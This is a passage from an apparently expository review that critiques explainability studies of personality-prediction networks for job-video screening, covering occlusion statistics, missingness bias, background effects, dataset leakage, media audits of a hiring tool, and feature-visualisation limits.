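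| Eyes | Negatively modulated agreeableness, positively modulated neuroticism and openness |

That makes 17 significant results out of 30. The lower half of the table is ambiguous because the wording changes halfway down. For background, skin and mouth, the paper describes the effect of covering the region, but for hair, nose and eyes, it describes the effect of the region itself on the trait. If the nose "negatively modulated" extraversion, a visible nose may have lowered the score, so covering it raised the score. The phrase could also be shorthand for covering the nose, in which case covering it lowered the score. The paper doesn't make clear which is meant.

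The paper also never mentions that the dataset's neuroticism labels are reversed, though its average faces with high "neuroticism" do have the more positive expressions. So the network almost certainly rated people as *calmer* when their mouths were covered. That is odd, because one would expect covering a smile to make a person look less comfortable.

Güçlütürk and colleagues concluded that different regions influenced different traits. Their conclusion is compatible with the nearly identical heat maps that Chen and colleagues found, since the same region can raise the predicted score for one trait and lower it for another.

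The conclusion also needs a test that the paper doesn't report. Covering the mouth had a statistically significant effect on openness but not on extraversion. If the t-values were 3.3 and 3.0, only the first would pass the corrected threshold, though the two are nearly the same. To show that the mouth matters more for openness than for extraversion, one has to compare the two changes directly, clip by clip.

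### Significant changes can be tiny

The paper's captions describe the plotted values as effect sizes, but they are t-values. A t-value divides the average change by its standard error, which shrinks as the number of clips *n* grows:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *d̄* is the average change and *s* is the standard deviation of the changes. Suppose covering the nose lowers a score by 0.0015 on average over 2,000 clips, with a standard deviation of 0.02. These numbers are invented because the paper reports neither quantity. The standard error is 0.02 / √2,000, or about 0.00045, which gives a *t* of about 3.35. With 30 tests, the corrected significance threshold is 0.05 / 30 = 0.0017, which corresponds to a *t* of about 3.15, so the result is significant.

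This shift is also negligible for any one person, because the network's typical error, about 0.089, is some 60 times as large. If the changes follow a bell curve, covering the nose lowers the score in 53 per cent of the clips and raises it in 47 per cent. With 100 clips instead of 2,000, *t* would be 0.75 and the result would not be statistically significant, even though the effect would be the same size.

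A real effect size doesn't depend on the number of clips. One common choice is the average change divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.075 in this example and equals the t-value divided by the square root of *n*. Over 2,000 clips, even a *t* of 10 gives an effect size of only 0.22. For a score that might affect someone's job, it would be more useful still to report the average change on the 0 to 1 scale and the share of people whose score moved by more than, say, 0.05.

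The t-test also assumes that the clips are independent, but many come from the same video, and Wu and colleagues count only 2,764 YouTube channels in the whole dataset. Two clips from one video usually show the same face and room, so covering the nose will probably have a similar effect on both. If the 2,000 clips in the example were 1,000 pairs of near-duplicates, *t* would fall to 2.37, below the threshold. The official test set is surely less repetitive than that, but an analysis that grouped clips by video would not have to assume that clips from the same video are independent.

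### Opposite effects cancel

A region can also matter a great deal when the result is not significant. Suppose half the people in the test set are smiling and half are frowning. Covering a smile lowers predicted extraversion by 0.05, and covering a frown raises it by 0.05. The average change is zero, and so is *t*, even though covering the mouth changed every score.

This may be why covering the mouth had no significant effect on extraversion, which annotators judged by deciding who was friendlier. Grant and colleagues found that smiling raised their networks' scores for "friendly", so it would be surprising if this network ignored smiling. The average can't show whether covering the mouth never changes the score or raises it in some images and lowers it in others.

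Averaging the sizes of the changes, ignoring their signs, would stop them from cancelling out. But every patch changes the score at least a little, so this average is above zero for any region and needs to be compared with the average for patches in unimportant places. Sorting the clips by what the region shows is more informative, for example by averaging separately over people who are pulling up their lip corners (AU12) and people who aren't. This would begin to show what the network has learned about mouths, which Güçlütürk and colleagues acknowledge their t-values can't show.

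Averaging over many faces makes most sense if covering the same part has a similar effect on each face. Zeiler and Fergus tested something close to this on five pictures of dogs facing the camera. They covered the same part of each dog's face, such as the left eye, and checked whether the features inside the network changed in the same direction from dog to dog. At the fifth layer, the measure of disagreement was about 0.07 for either eye and 0.08 for the nose, compared with 0.11 for random parts of the dog. At the seventh layer, the difference between face parts and random parts had almost disappeared. Some of the agreement may come from the patches themselves, since a grey patch in roughly the same place could change the features similarly whatever it covered.

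### Removing narrow bands of sound

In the third experiment, Güçlütürk and colleagues left the frame unchanged and filtered the soundtrack instead. They used 100 filters, each of which removed a band 30 hertz wide. The centres of the bands were evenly spaced from 50 to 3,000 hertz, so the bands lay almost edge to edge.

Many bands influenced agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism, and both low and high frequencies tended to raise those scores. Extraversion and openness responded to fewer bands, all of them low, and those bands lowered the scores. The signs are clearer here than for the face regions, because the caption explains that a positive value means the sound normally raises the trait. (For neuroticism, that again means seeming more comfortable.)

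The researchers link low frequencies to vowels and those above 1,500 hertz to consonants. They suggest that extraversion and openness depended mostly on how people pronounced their vowels. The evidence for this is thin, because vowels also have energy above 1,500 hertz, and the low bands contain the pitch of the voice, background music and the hum of a computer fan. The soundtrack was sampled at 16,000 hertz, so it contained frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, but the researchers left more than 60 per cent of that range untested. Much of the energy of consonants such as "s" lies in the untested part.

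Filtering out a fixed frequency band also removes different parts of different people's voices. A filter at 120 hertz removes the basic pitch of many men's voices but not of most women's, whereas the nose mask is at least positioned over each person's nose.

Güçlütürk and colleagues also suggest that the network may rely more on the picture than on the sound for extraversion and openness. A simpler test would be to compare the effect of silencing the whole soundtrack with the effect of blanking the frame. Removing 30 hertz at a time is a poor measure of the sound's total contribution, because a voice with a pitch of 120 hertz also has overtones at 240, 360 and so on, and the network could still pick up the pitch from those.

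### Cues that stand in for each other

Faces have the same kind of redundancy. A broad smile raises the lip corners and also wrinkles the skin around the eyes. Suppose a network adds 0.2 to the score for a smile. It might need only one of these signs, or it might need both:

| Covered | Score if one sign is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mouth | 0.7 | 0.5 |
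| Eyes | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Mouth and eyes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If one sign of the smile is enough, covering one region at a time gives zero for both, so the smile seems not to matter. If both are needed, each region gets the full 0.2, and the total is 0.4 even though the smile was worth only 0.2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that occlusion measures what a region contributes when everything else is visible and ignores all other combinations.

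One remedy is to cover several regions at once. Six regions have 64 combinations, including the untouched frame, so testing them all on 2,000 clips would take 128,000 runs. That is feasible with one frame per clip, but trying every combination of 7,300 small squares is impossible. The RISE method instead covers random parts of the picture many times and, for each pixel, averages the scores from the masks that left it visible.

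With all 64 combinations, one can also calculate Shapley values, which average a region's effect over every order in which the regions could be covered. In the table, the mouth and eyes would each get 0.1 in both columns. These values add up correctly, but they don't show whether one sign was enough. Publishing the scores for the combinations themselves is better.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) presents DeepLIFT, an alternative method that compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input. One version treats positive and negative contributions separately and can find dependencies that other methods miss, but it requires access to the network's layers.

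The soundtrack was left intact during the image experiments, so it could also make up for a covered cue. For example, a person can still sound friendly when a grey patch hides their smile. This problem is limited because the network's last layer adds a weighted sum of visual features to a weighted sum of sound features, and then squashes the total. Covering the mouth therefore changes the total by the same amount whatever the person sounds like. The voice only affects how strongly that change shows in the final score.

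### A grey patch is not neutral

Covering a mouth with grey hides it but also adds a grey shape to the image. Such shapes are rare in training images, and a network may respond to the shape itself.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random patches of 16 by 16 pixels in images given to a residual network that names objects. The network's predictions shifted towards a few classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had nothing to do with what was still visible.

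They also tested LIME, a method that covers different combinations of image regions to find the important ones. They ran it with eight fill colours. For the residual network, the regions it selected with different colours matched little more than random selections would.

*Deep Impression* is also a residual network, and it was not trained on frames with grey patches. A trait network outputs scores, not labels such as "crossword puzzle", so the problem would be harder to notice. Covering the nose would change the score, and the researcher would attribute the change to the nose even if the grey patch caused it. The average faces with high scores are brighter and more colourful, so the network may have learned to give more colourful images higher scores. A grey patch would then lower the scores wherever it was placed.

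Covering large regions makes this worse. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, report that the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing. One of their networks correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but classified the scan as healthy after they covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible.

The background in a typical video frame is many times larger than the nose. Even in the closely cropped images of *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025), the background takes up 33 per cent of the picture and the nose 2.4 per cent. That study lists the share of the image covered next to each occlusion result, so readers can judge how much of the effect might be due to size. Güçlütürk and colleagues don't give the sizes of their regions.

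An easy control would be to cover an unimportant area with a patch of the same size and shape, such as a nose-shaped patch on a plain wall, and subtract its effect. This doesn't work for the background, because no other part of the frame is large enough. To find out whether the background matters, researchers can instead train a network on images without it.

### Better ways to cover a face

The simplest improvement is to repeat the experiment with several fills, such as grey, black, random pixels and the average colour of the picture. If covering the mouth lowers the predicted extraversion with all of them, the colour of the patch is probably not the reason. Four fills need four times as many runs, and if the results disagree, it is still unclear which fill to trust.

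*Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (2016) filled the covered area with skin colour to avoid unnatural edges. In its example, covering the mouth clearly reduced two models' happiness scores, while covering the eyes sometimes raised them. Still, a face with smooth skin where the mouth should be is at least as strange as one with a grey patch.

Blurring keeps the rough colours and removes the detail. The supplement to *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes* describes a version that uses blurred circles whose edges fade out, instead of hard-edged squares filled with the average colour. Hair colour, skin tone and the outline of the head remain visible after blurring, and a wide smile may too, so a region may be important even if blurring it doesn't change the score.

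Inpainting uses a second model to fill the hole with something realistic, and the result looks most like a normal face. But if the mouth is covered and the eyes look cheerful, the second model will probably fill in a smile, and the score will hardly change even if smiles affect it strongly. Averaging over many different fills helps, but it requires many more runs and compares the score with that of a typical mouth for this face. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) considers both blurring and inpainting good candidates, but warns that the choice of inpainting model or blur can create new problems.

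Jain and colleagues prefer to remove part of the image without filling the hole. A vision transformer cuts the picture into small pieces and processes them as a set, so a program can leave some out. In their tests, leaving pieces out largely removed the bias. However, a convolutional network needs a complete picture, and the plain Vision Transformer in the benchmark by Liao and colleagues had learned almost nothing about apparent personality.

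They also retrained the residual network on pictures with half the patches missing, which made it much less sensitive to missing patches. Retraining takes computing time and access to the training data. It also produces a new network, so an explanation of the new network's scores may not apply to the network that scored the applicant.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the network's outputs without retraining it. They collect predictions for the same inputs with and without missing parts, and fit a simple linear correction to align the two sets. On medical data, this often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. They tested the method on classifiers. A version for trait scores would have to be fitted on frames with patches in random places, because a correction fitted on frames with covered mouths would remove the average effect of covering mouths, which the experiment is meant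 to measure.

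## Does the network use the face or the room behind it?

Several groups working with the First Impressions dataset found that the background contributes to a network's scores, but Ras and colleagues found that it hardly matters. The earlier groups covered parts of the frame or combined several networks, while Ras and colleagues trained separate networks on faces and on backgrounds. Ras and colleagues also suspected that a flaw in the dataset lets a network do well by recognising rooms it was trained on.

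### Evidence that the background contributes

When Güçlütürk and colleagues greyed out everything except the head and neck, predicted extraversion rose and predicted conscientiousness fell. The 2016 contest winners examined 12 random frames, and according to Ras and colleagues' summary, the results also suggested that the background affects the predictions.

Fusion studies test whether a model predicts better when it gets information about the scene as well as the face. In *Combining Deep Facial and Ambient Features for First Impression Estimation*, Gürpınar, Kaya and Salah retrained an existing face-recognition network on about 30,000 photographs of emotional expressions and ran it on the cropped faces from each clip. They ran a second existing network, trained to name objects, on the clip's first frame. A linear model then predicted the traits from either network's features or both. The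 last row of the table shows the score of a constant guess on the official test set, according to Escalante and colleagues.

| Input (mean accuracy) | Mean | O | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face and whole frame | 0.904 | 0.907 | 0.902 | 0.909 | 0.904 | 0.899 |
| Face | 0.902 | 0.904 | 0.899 | 0.909 | 0.903 | 0.897 |
| Whole frame | 0.890 | 0.894 | 0.892 | 0.886 | 0.895 | 0.884 |
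| Constant guess | 0.881 | 0.883 | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.894 | 0.877 |

Adding the frame raised the average by 0.002, which is small even on this compressed scale. The gain was largest for openness and conscientiousness, at 0.003 each, and there was none for extraversion. On its own, the frame cut the error of a constant guess by about 14 per cent for conscientiousness, 7 per cent for extraversion and 1 per cent for agreeableness. This makes some sense, because annotators judged conscientiousness by choosing the more organised person, and a tidy or messy room is a clue to that. It also fits the drop in conscientiousness when Güçlütürk and colleagues covered the background.

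However, the "scene" features came from the whole frame, including the face, so the improvement could come from the room, clothes, posture, or something about the face that the emotion network had missed. A follow-up, *Multimodal Fusion of Audio, Scene, and Face Features for First Impression Estimation*, added sound. Ras and colleagues point out that scene features helped there too, but that the scene again included the face.

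### The same rooms in training and test

Researchers test a network on clips it hasn't seen in training to find out whether what it learned applies to new people. The official split of the First Impressions dataset doesn't quite allow this. Ras and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the test clips (about 1,660) come from the same videos as 46 per cent of the training clips (about 2,760).

Suppose a woman films herself in front of a green curtain, and the organisers cut the video into four clips. Three go into the training set with extraversion labels around 0.7, and the fourth goes into the test set. A network can learn to associate this curtain with 0.7 and get the fourth clip nearly right, even if green curtains have nothing to do with extraversion. That association doesn't help it predict the personality of anyone it hasn't seen before.

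Escalante and colleagues, who include the dataset's organisers, had already reported nearly the same figure, with 84 per cent of test clips and 83.7 per cent of validation clips coming from the same video as at least one training clip. Splitting the clips at random could produce this overlap. Of the 3,060 videos, 721 supplied a single clip and the other 2,339 supplied up to six. If equal numbers of those 2,339 supplied two, three, four, five and six clips, a random split would give an overlap of about 85 per cent.

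The organisers argue in their defence that clips from one video come from different moments, so the pose, camera angle and behaviour can all change. The labels can change too, since the annotators judged each clip separately. *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019) also notes that one person may have different labels in different videos. These differences make memorising less useful, but the room behind a vlogger usually looks much the same in clips from one video.

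The same faces recur along with the same rooms. Ventura and colleagues found that a network trained on cropped faces did as well as one trained on whole frames, but repeated faces could have raised both networks' scores. The overlap therefore inflates scores generally, and it isn't obvious whether it favours the face or the background.

Ras and colleagues count the fusion study by Gürpınar and colleagues among those affected. This is true of its contest result, but not of the comparison in the table above. For the comparison, Gürpınar and colleagues split the training clips into five parts, with each person in only one, then trained on four parts and tested on the fifth. The small gain from using the whole frame therefore can't come from recognising rooms seen in training. Accuracy rose from 0.904 in this stricter test to 0.909 on the official test set, perhaps partly because some videos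 were familiar, though the final model also had more clips to learn from.

Newer datasets avoid the problem. For example, the UDIVA recordings, described in *Context-Aware Personality Inference in Dyadic Scenarios* (2020), are split so that no participant appears in more than one subset.

### Retraining on faces and backgrounds separately

Ras and colleagues made new splits by sorting the videos alphabetically by name and keeping all clips from a video together. This gave 6,744 clips for training, 1,580 for validation and 1,676 for testing, with no video in more than one set. They then prepared four kinds of input:

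- **Face only:** a crop of the face, aligned so that the eyes, nose and mouth are always in the same place.
- **Background only:** a square from the left or right edge of the frame, whichever is farther from the face. They first filled the box around the face with the average colour of the rest of the picture.
- **Face and background:** both crops from the same frame, each processed by its own network, with a final layer that combines the two.
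- **Entire frame:** the whole picture, with nothing covered.

They ran all four conditions on three networks. One was the visual half of *Deep Impression*, the network that Güçlütürk and colleagues had explained with occlusion. The other two were copies of ResNet18, a standard residual network with 18 layers. One copy started from random weights and the other from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of objects.

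Ras and colleagues trained each network on one random frame per clip in every pass through the data. For testing, they averaged the network's predictions over all frames of a clip. They then averaged the five predicted traits, averaged the five labels, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two averages.

To compare two correlations, they used Fisher's transformation. It stretches the scale near 1, so that the margin of error is about the same everywhere:

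$$z = \frac{\operatorname{artanh}\rho_1 - \operatorname{artanh}\rho_2}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_1-3} + \frac{1}{N_2-3}}}$$

With 1,676 test clips in each condition, the denominator of *z* is about 0.035. For *Deep Impression*, the comparison between face and background gave a *z* of 6.83, which corresponds to a gap of 0.236 between the Fisher-transformed correlations. If the face network had a correlation of 0.50, the background network's would be about 0.30.

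The paper shows the correlations only in a plot and gives numbers only for the *z*-values, so the next table converts all the *z*-values in this way. The 0.50 in the top row is an assumption, and only the differences within a column come from the experiment.

| Input | Deep Impression | ResNet18 | ResNet18, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Face and background | 0.36 | 0.48 (n.s.) | 0.42 |
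| Entire frame | 0.33 | 0.47 (n.s.) | 0.53 (n.s.) |
| Background only | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

(The mark "n.s." means that the difference from the face alone was not statistically significant.)

All three networks predicted personality better from the face than from the background. Adding a background network to the face network never improved the predictions, and made them significantly worse for two of the three. The pre-trained network did about as well on the entire frame as on the face, while *Deep Impression* did much worse on the entire frame.

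Predictions from the background alone still correlated with the labels well above chance in every network (*p* < 0.00001). The phrase "hardly matters" in the paper's title is fair in that the background added little, but it understates how much information the background contained.

### How far the retraining result goes

The background crops include the person's body as well as the room. Ras and colleagues deliberately left the body in to test whether anything besides the face influenced the predictions. Shoulders, hands, clothes and long hair can appear in the crop, and a network may be able to guess someone's age or gender from them. The lighting and camera quality are also visible. So the correlation for "background only" doesn't show that the room itself influenced the predictions.

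Each crop is a square from one side of the frame, so it also leaves out anything on the other side, such as a bookshelf.

Learning from faces was also easier because aligned faces resemble each other far more than rooms do. Ras and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how much the pixels vary around the average image (a standard deviation of 54.1 for faces and 71.6 for backgrounds). The training set has only 2,060 videos, which may be enough for a network to learn to recognize a smile but not a tidy room. Pre-training on objects narrowed the performance gap between face and background, as one would expect if the networks without it had trouble interpreting rooms.

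The drop after adding the background is strange, because the final layer could have given the background a weight of zero and matched the face network. Ras and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the background, but it may come from how they trained the combination. They froze the two finished networks and trained only the last layer, using the same clips they had used to train the two networks. If the background network had memorised many of the training rooms, its predictions would be misleadingly accurate on those clips, and the last layer would give them too much weight. Training the last layer on clips that weren't used to train either network would avoid this. Until somebody does so, the result shows only that this way of adding the background didn't help, and the background may still contain useful information.

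The comparison with the entire frame has a different problem, because it changes two things at once. The network can see the room, but the face is smaller and could be anywhere in the picture, instead of large and aligned. If the two effects cancel out, the network does about equally well on both inputs, as the pre-trained network did.

Averaging the results for the five traits hides any differences between them. If the room helps the network predict only conscientiousness, as the figures from Gürpınar and colleagues weakly suggest, most of that improvement would disappear in the average.

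The statistics also have two problems, with opposite effects. The formula assumes that the two correlations come from different clips, but both come from the same 1,676. This usually understates the significance of a difference, so some of the differences marked "n.s." may be real. The test clips also come from only 500 videos, and treating clips from the same video as independent overstates significance. In the extreme case where extra clips from a video add no information, the *z* for face against background in the pre-trained network would fall from 3.71 to about 2.0, just below the paper's threshold. The *z* values for the other two networks would still exceed it.

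Finally, the new splits separate videos but not people, so the same vlogger may appear in both training and test, perhaps in the same room. Escalante and colleagues compared the labels of different videos from the same YouTube user, so some vloggers must have more than one video in the dataset. This leak is probably smaller than the original one.

### Why covering and retraining can disagree

Covering the background shows what one trained network responds to. This can easily differ from what a new network of the same kind can learn from the background, which is what retraining on it shows.

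A network trained on the official split may have memorised the green curtain. Covering the curtain in the test clip would then change the score, and the occlusion map would correctly highlight it. On the splits by Ras and colleagues, the curtain appears in only one of the sets, so memorising it doesn't help with the test, and retraining would correctly show that it has no value.

Suppose instead that tidy rooms are associated with high conscientiousness labels, but a network trained on whole frames uses only the face. Covering the room would not change that network's predictions, even though a network retrained on rooms alone would predict the labels reasonably well.

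Ras and colleagues therefore have a plausible explanation for the earlier findings, but they didn't test it. They trained their networks only on the new splits, so we don't know how much the overlap helped. They also didn't test those networks with the backgrounds covered. If the background mattered much less to them than to the original network, the likely reason would be that the original had memorised rooms.

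For a job applicant, what the network responds to matters more than how much useful information the room contains. Rooms contain hardly any, but an employer's software could still mark applicants down because of them.

### Changing the room in a real interview system

Bavarian public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested this in 2021 on software from Retorio, a Munich start-up that produces Big Five profiles from application videos. Retorio's model is not public, so the journalists could only change the videos and compare the results. Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes the design. The team recorded several hundred clips and made two kinds of comparison, changing one thing at a time:

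1. An actress answered the interview questions in different outfits, keeping to the same text and the same manner.
2. Video producers edited existing recordings of a diverse group of people, for example by putting in a different background.

The second design is stronger because editing the video changes only the room and keeps the face, words and timing the same. Even a good actress can't give exactly the same performance twice, so some of the difference in score between two outfits could come from a slightly warmer smile. One would need several takes in the same outfit to know how much the score varies without a change of clothes.

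Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports these results, without numbers:

| Change | Reported effect on the profile |
|---|---|
| Actress wears glasses | Less conscientious |
| Actress wears a headscarf | Much less neurotic |
| Bookshelf or art behind an Asian participant, compared with a plain background | Much more conscientious, significantly less neurotic |
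| Darker video of a Black woman | Less agreeable, more neurotic |
| Changes to the sound | Little effect |

The software probably wasn't relying on memorised rooms, because the producers added the bookshelf themselves. It responded to bookshelves, or to something that comes with them, such as a busier picture. The direction of the effect matches the hints from the First Impressions dataset, where the background seemed to matter for conscientiousness. But Retorio may have trained its model on quite different data.

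The result for the darkened video is harder to interpret. Inverse describes it as a hint of racial bias, but darkening might have the same effect on anyone. Testing this would require darkening videos of people with lighter skin by the same amount and comparing the changes.

Retorio replied that such factors also count in a normal job interview. That would be a reasonable defence if the tool openly predicted first impressions, since the people whose impressions it learns from may well be impressed by bookshelves. But a bookshelf should not affect the kind of profile the developers described. According to Bayerischer Rundfunk, they said that their software analyses voice, language, gestures and facial expressions to build a profile based on behaviour.

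A year later, Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth of the University of Cambridge let the public try something similar. With six computer-science students, they built the "Personality Machine", a simple tool that rates photographs on the Big Five. The university's *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous, researchers argue* reports that changes in expression, clothing, lighting and background could produce radically different scores. BBC News' *AI tools fail to reduce recruitment bias* includes a screenshot of the scores changing with the light. One of the students, Euan Ong, explained that such models often pick up accidental correlations between personality and properties like brightness.

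This demonstration is much weaker evidence than the broadcaster's test. The students called their model a toy version of what they believed companies use, so real products may not share its faults. The academic paper released with it, *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (Drage and Mackereth, 2022), examines how Retorio, myInterview and HireVue advertise their products as free of bias, but doesn't measure scores. It cites the broadcaster's findings as one reason for choosing Retorio.

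More recently, Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2025) automated the editing in *Behind the Screens*. They used generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, to change job applicants' apparent gender, ethnicity or age. A separate classifier confirmed that the edits had changed the intended attribute. The researchers then compared the scores from a current personality model, without needing access to its inner workings. The method covers pictures, sound and text, and it revealed significant disparities between groups.

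Mujtaba and Mahapatra changed the person, but the same approach would work for the room. An auditor could place a few hundred people in front of the same ten backgrounds and report how far each person's score moves on the 0 to 1 scale. It would also help to cut each person out and paste them back into their own room, because the editing itself may change the score.

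## What do average faces and unit visualisations show?

Covering a mouth or swapping a background shows which parts of an image a network is sensitive to, but not what it has learned to detect there. Researchers have tried to find out by averaging the faces that score highest on a trait, collecting the images that most strongly activate one part of the network, or editing a face until its score changes.

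### Averaging the highest and lowest scorers

Güçlütürk and colleagues made what they call representative faces alongside their occlusion experiments. For a face with high extraversion, the procedure was:

1. Pick the 100 test clips with the highest extraversion labels.
2. Take the first and last frame of each clip, which gives 200 frames.
3. Let a program find 77 landmarks on each face and join them into a mesh of triangles.
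4. Average the positions of the triangles over all the faces to get a template.
5. Stretch every triangle of every face to fit the template, then average the colours.

Without the stretching, one person's eyebrow would overlap another's eyelid, blurring the average. The researchers did the same for the 100 lowest scorers on each trait. They then repeated the process with clips chosen by the network's predictions instead of the labels, and made separate averages for women and men, for a total of 60 average faces.

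On every trait, the high scorers' faces were brighter and more colourful and had more positive expressions. High scorers also looked more female and low scorers more male, and this was clearer in the averages based on labels than in those based on predictions. High and low scorers still looked clearly different in the separate averages for women and for men, so the differences don't come only from a larger share of women among the high scorers.

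The average face of high scorers on openness looked much like that of high scorers on agreeableness, and the average faces of low scorers on different traits also resembled each other, especially among women. Some of these averages may contain many of the same people, because people's judgements of different traits are often highly correlated, as Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021) point out in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces*. For example, 60 of the top 100 clips for openness could also be in the top 100 for extraversion. The paper that presents the average faces doesn't report how many clips they share, though this would be easy to count.

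For the same reason, a close match between the label averages and the prediction averages explains little about how the network makes its predictions. If the network predicts the labels well, selecting clips by prediction will give many of the same clips as selecting them by label, whatever the network uses to predict them.

Güçlütürk and colleagues judged all of this by eye. Rare features also fade in their averages, as they do in Grant and colleagues' averaged pictures. If 15 of the 100 people wear glasses, the average shows only a faint shadow around the eyes.

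### Why the average can't identify the cue

Suppose 80 of the 100 highest scorers are smiling, and 40 of the 100 lowest. If a smile lifts the lip corners by 5 pixels, they sit 4 pixels above neutral in the high scorers' average face and 2 pixels above in the low scorers'. The high scorers' average face looks friendlier, but this doesn't by itself show that the network gives people higher scores for smiling.

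But suppose that everyone who smiles in these clips sits in bright light, and nobody else does. A "smile network" adds 0.2 to the score for a smile, regardless of the light, while a "light network" adds 0.2 for bright light, regardless of the mouth. Both respond to the voice in the same way, which is why 20 people without a smile are in the top 100.

The two networks give each clip the same score, so they select the same 200 people and their average faces are identical. For both networks, the average high-scoring face has a brightly lit smile, although only one network uses smiles.

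In real videos, smiles and good lighting are much less strongly correlated, so the averages of the two networks would differ a little. That doesn't help a researcher who has only one network and one pair of averages. The actual high-scoring faces were both brighter and more smiling, and the averages don't show which of these the network used, or whether it used something else correlated with them.

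### Looking for detectors inside the network

Ventura and colleagues looked at individual units instead. A unit is one filter in a convolutional layer, and it produces one feature map. The last convolutional layer they examined has 512 units, each with a map of 14 by 14 cells.

For each unit, the researchers found the 50 images that produced the strongest response anywhere on its map. They marked the cell where the response peaked in each image and added up the marks to get a histogram over the grid. Because the faces were aligned, each cell covers roughly the same part of every face. The researchers could therefore draw masks for the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth on an average face and count how many of a unit's 50 peaks fell inside each mask. A unit with 45 peaks in the mouth mask would be a strong candidate for a mouth detector.

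They found units that specialised in each of the four parts, although the network was trained without being given the locations of those parts. The deeper the layer, the more its peaks were concentrated in a few places. By inspecting the images by hand, they also found units that respond to eyes with glasses. The histogram alone can't show this, because glasses sit where the eyes are.

With so many units, a few will look specialised by chance. If the mouth mask covers 12 of the 196 cells, a unit whose peaks are scattered at random will have about three of its 50 peaks there, but the best of 512 such units will have about nine. The paper shows the best five units for each part of the face but doesn't list their counts. Random scatter is also too easy a baseline, because the eyes, nostrils and lips have most of the edges and contrast in a face. Even a network with random weights might peak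 there more often than on the cheeks.

A mouth detector also doesn't have to affect the score, because the later layers may give it almost no weight, as with the lettering on Zeiler and Fergus's car. Finding the detector shows that the information is available in the network. To test whether the score depends on it, one could set that unit's map to zero and run the network again.

### Did personality training create the detectors?

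Like the 2016 winners, Ventura and colleagues started with VGG-Face, a face-recognition network, and trained it further on the First Impressions clips. The network could have had its eye and mouth detectors before this training on personality labels.

A different network gives good reason to suspect this. In *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, Sun, Wang and Tang (2014) trained DeepID2+ on about 290,000 images of 12,000 people. They trained it only to identify the person and to tell whether two images showed the same one. They never taught it attributes such as gender, yet its top layer contained units that responded consistently to them. For some attributes, a single unit identified the attribute correctly about 97 per cent of the time in people the network hadn't seen.

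Face-recognition features can predict first impressions without further training of the network. Keles and colleagues used the 128 features that a face-recognition network calculates for each face to fit linear models to people's ratings of 183 photographs. They did this because earlier studies had found that features from networks trained only on identities, or even only on objects, predict social judgements. Training on personality labels may therefore have changed Ventura and colleagues' units very little.

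The most direct control is to repeat the analysis on VGG-Face itself. Further training adjusts a unit's weights but leaves the unit in its place, so a researcher can compare unit 200 before and after. Ventura and colleagues report no such comparison. A useful addition would be a network that starts from random weights and learns only from the personality labels:

| VGG-Face before personality training | Network trained only on personality | Likely origin of the detectors |
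|---|---|---|
| Has detectors | Has none | Face recognition |
| Has none | Has detectors | Personality training |
| Has detectors | Has detectors | Either is enough, but face recognition came first here |

Even if the detectors existed before personality training, the training might have sharpened some of them. To measure that, researchers could also continue training a copy of VGG-Face on the same clips with the scores shuffled. Any change that also appears in this copy comes from the new images rather than from people's actual scores.

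The units' origin matters most for those that detect glasses. Glasses help to identify someone who always wears them, so a network can learn to detect them from face-recognition training alone. Finding these units in the personality network therefore isn't evidence that annotators judged people by their glasses, or that the network uses glasses to predict personality.

### Pictures made to excite a unit

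The 50 images behind each histogram are real, so they also show whatever happened to accompany the feature the unit detects. Feature visualisation is meant to avoid this by generating an image instead. A program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to make the unit respond more strongly. If the unit detects glasses, the image should fill with rims and lenses.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which such pictures are completely misleading. They added a small circuit to an object-recognition network, with a classifier that tells real photographs from the artificial images produced during visualisation. One altered unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation showed a doughnut because the circuit switched the unit to a different pattern for artificial images. The researchers could make the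 visualisations of the last layer's units show any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

A company that sells personality scores could have a motive to hide a circuit in its network if a regulator relied on such pictures, though nobody suspects Ventura and colleagues of doing this.

The second experiment used an ordinary network. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate the same units as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues measured this similarity in every layer, on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where a "cat" visualisation resembled cat photographs no more than it resembled photographs of pizza. The similarity rose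 only in the last third.

They also proved a limit that applies however the pictures look. A visualisation shows where a unit's response is highest (or lowest), which reveals very little about its response to anything else. Suppose two units respond only to the width of a smile, and both responses rise from 0 for a closed mouth to 1 for the broadest grin. A half-smile might give 0.05 in one unit and 0.95 in the other. Their visualisations would be identical, even though the units respond differently to most faces.

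Someone who knows only the extremes can always guess the midpoint, and will never be wrong by more than half the range:

$$|f(x) - \text{guess}| \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method of interpreting the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. This holds even if the response is known to only ever rise, as in the example. A guarantee is possible under very strong assumptions, such as a straight-line response to a single input.

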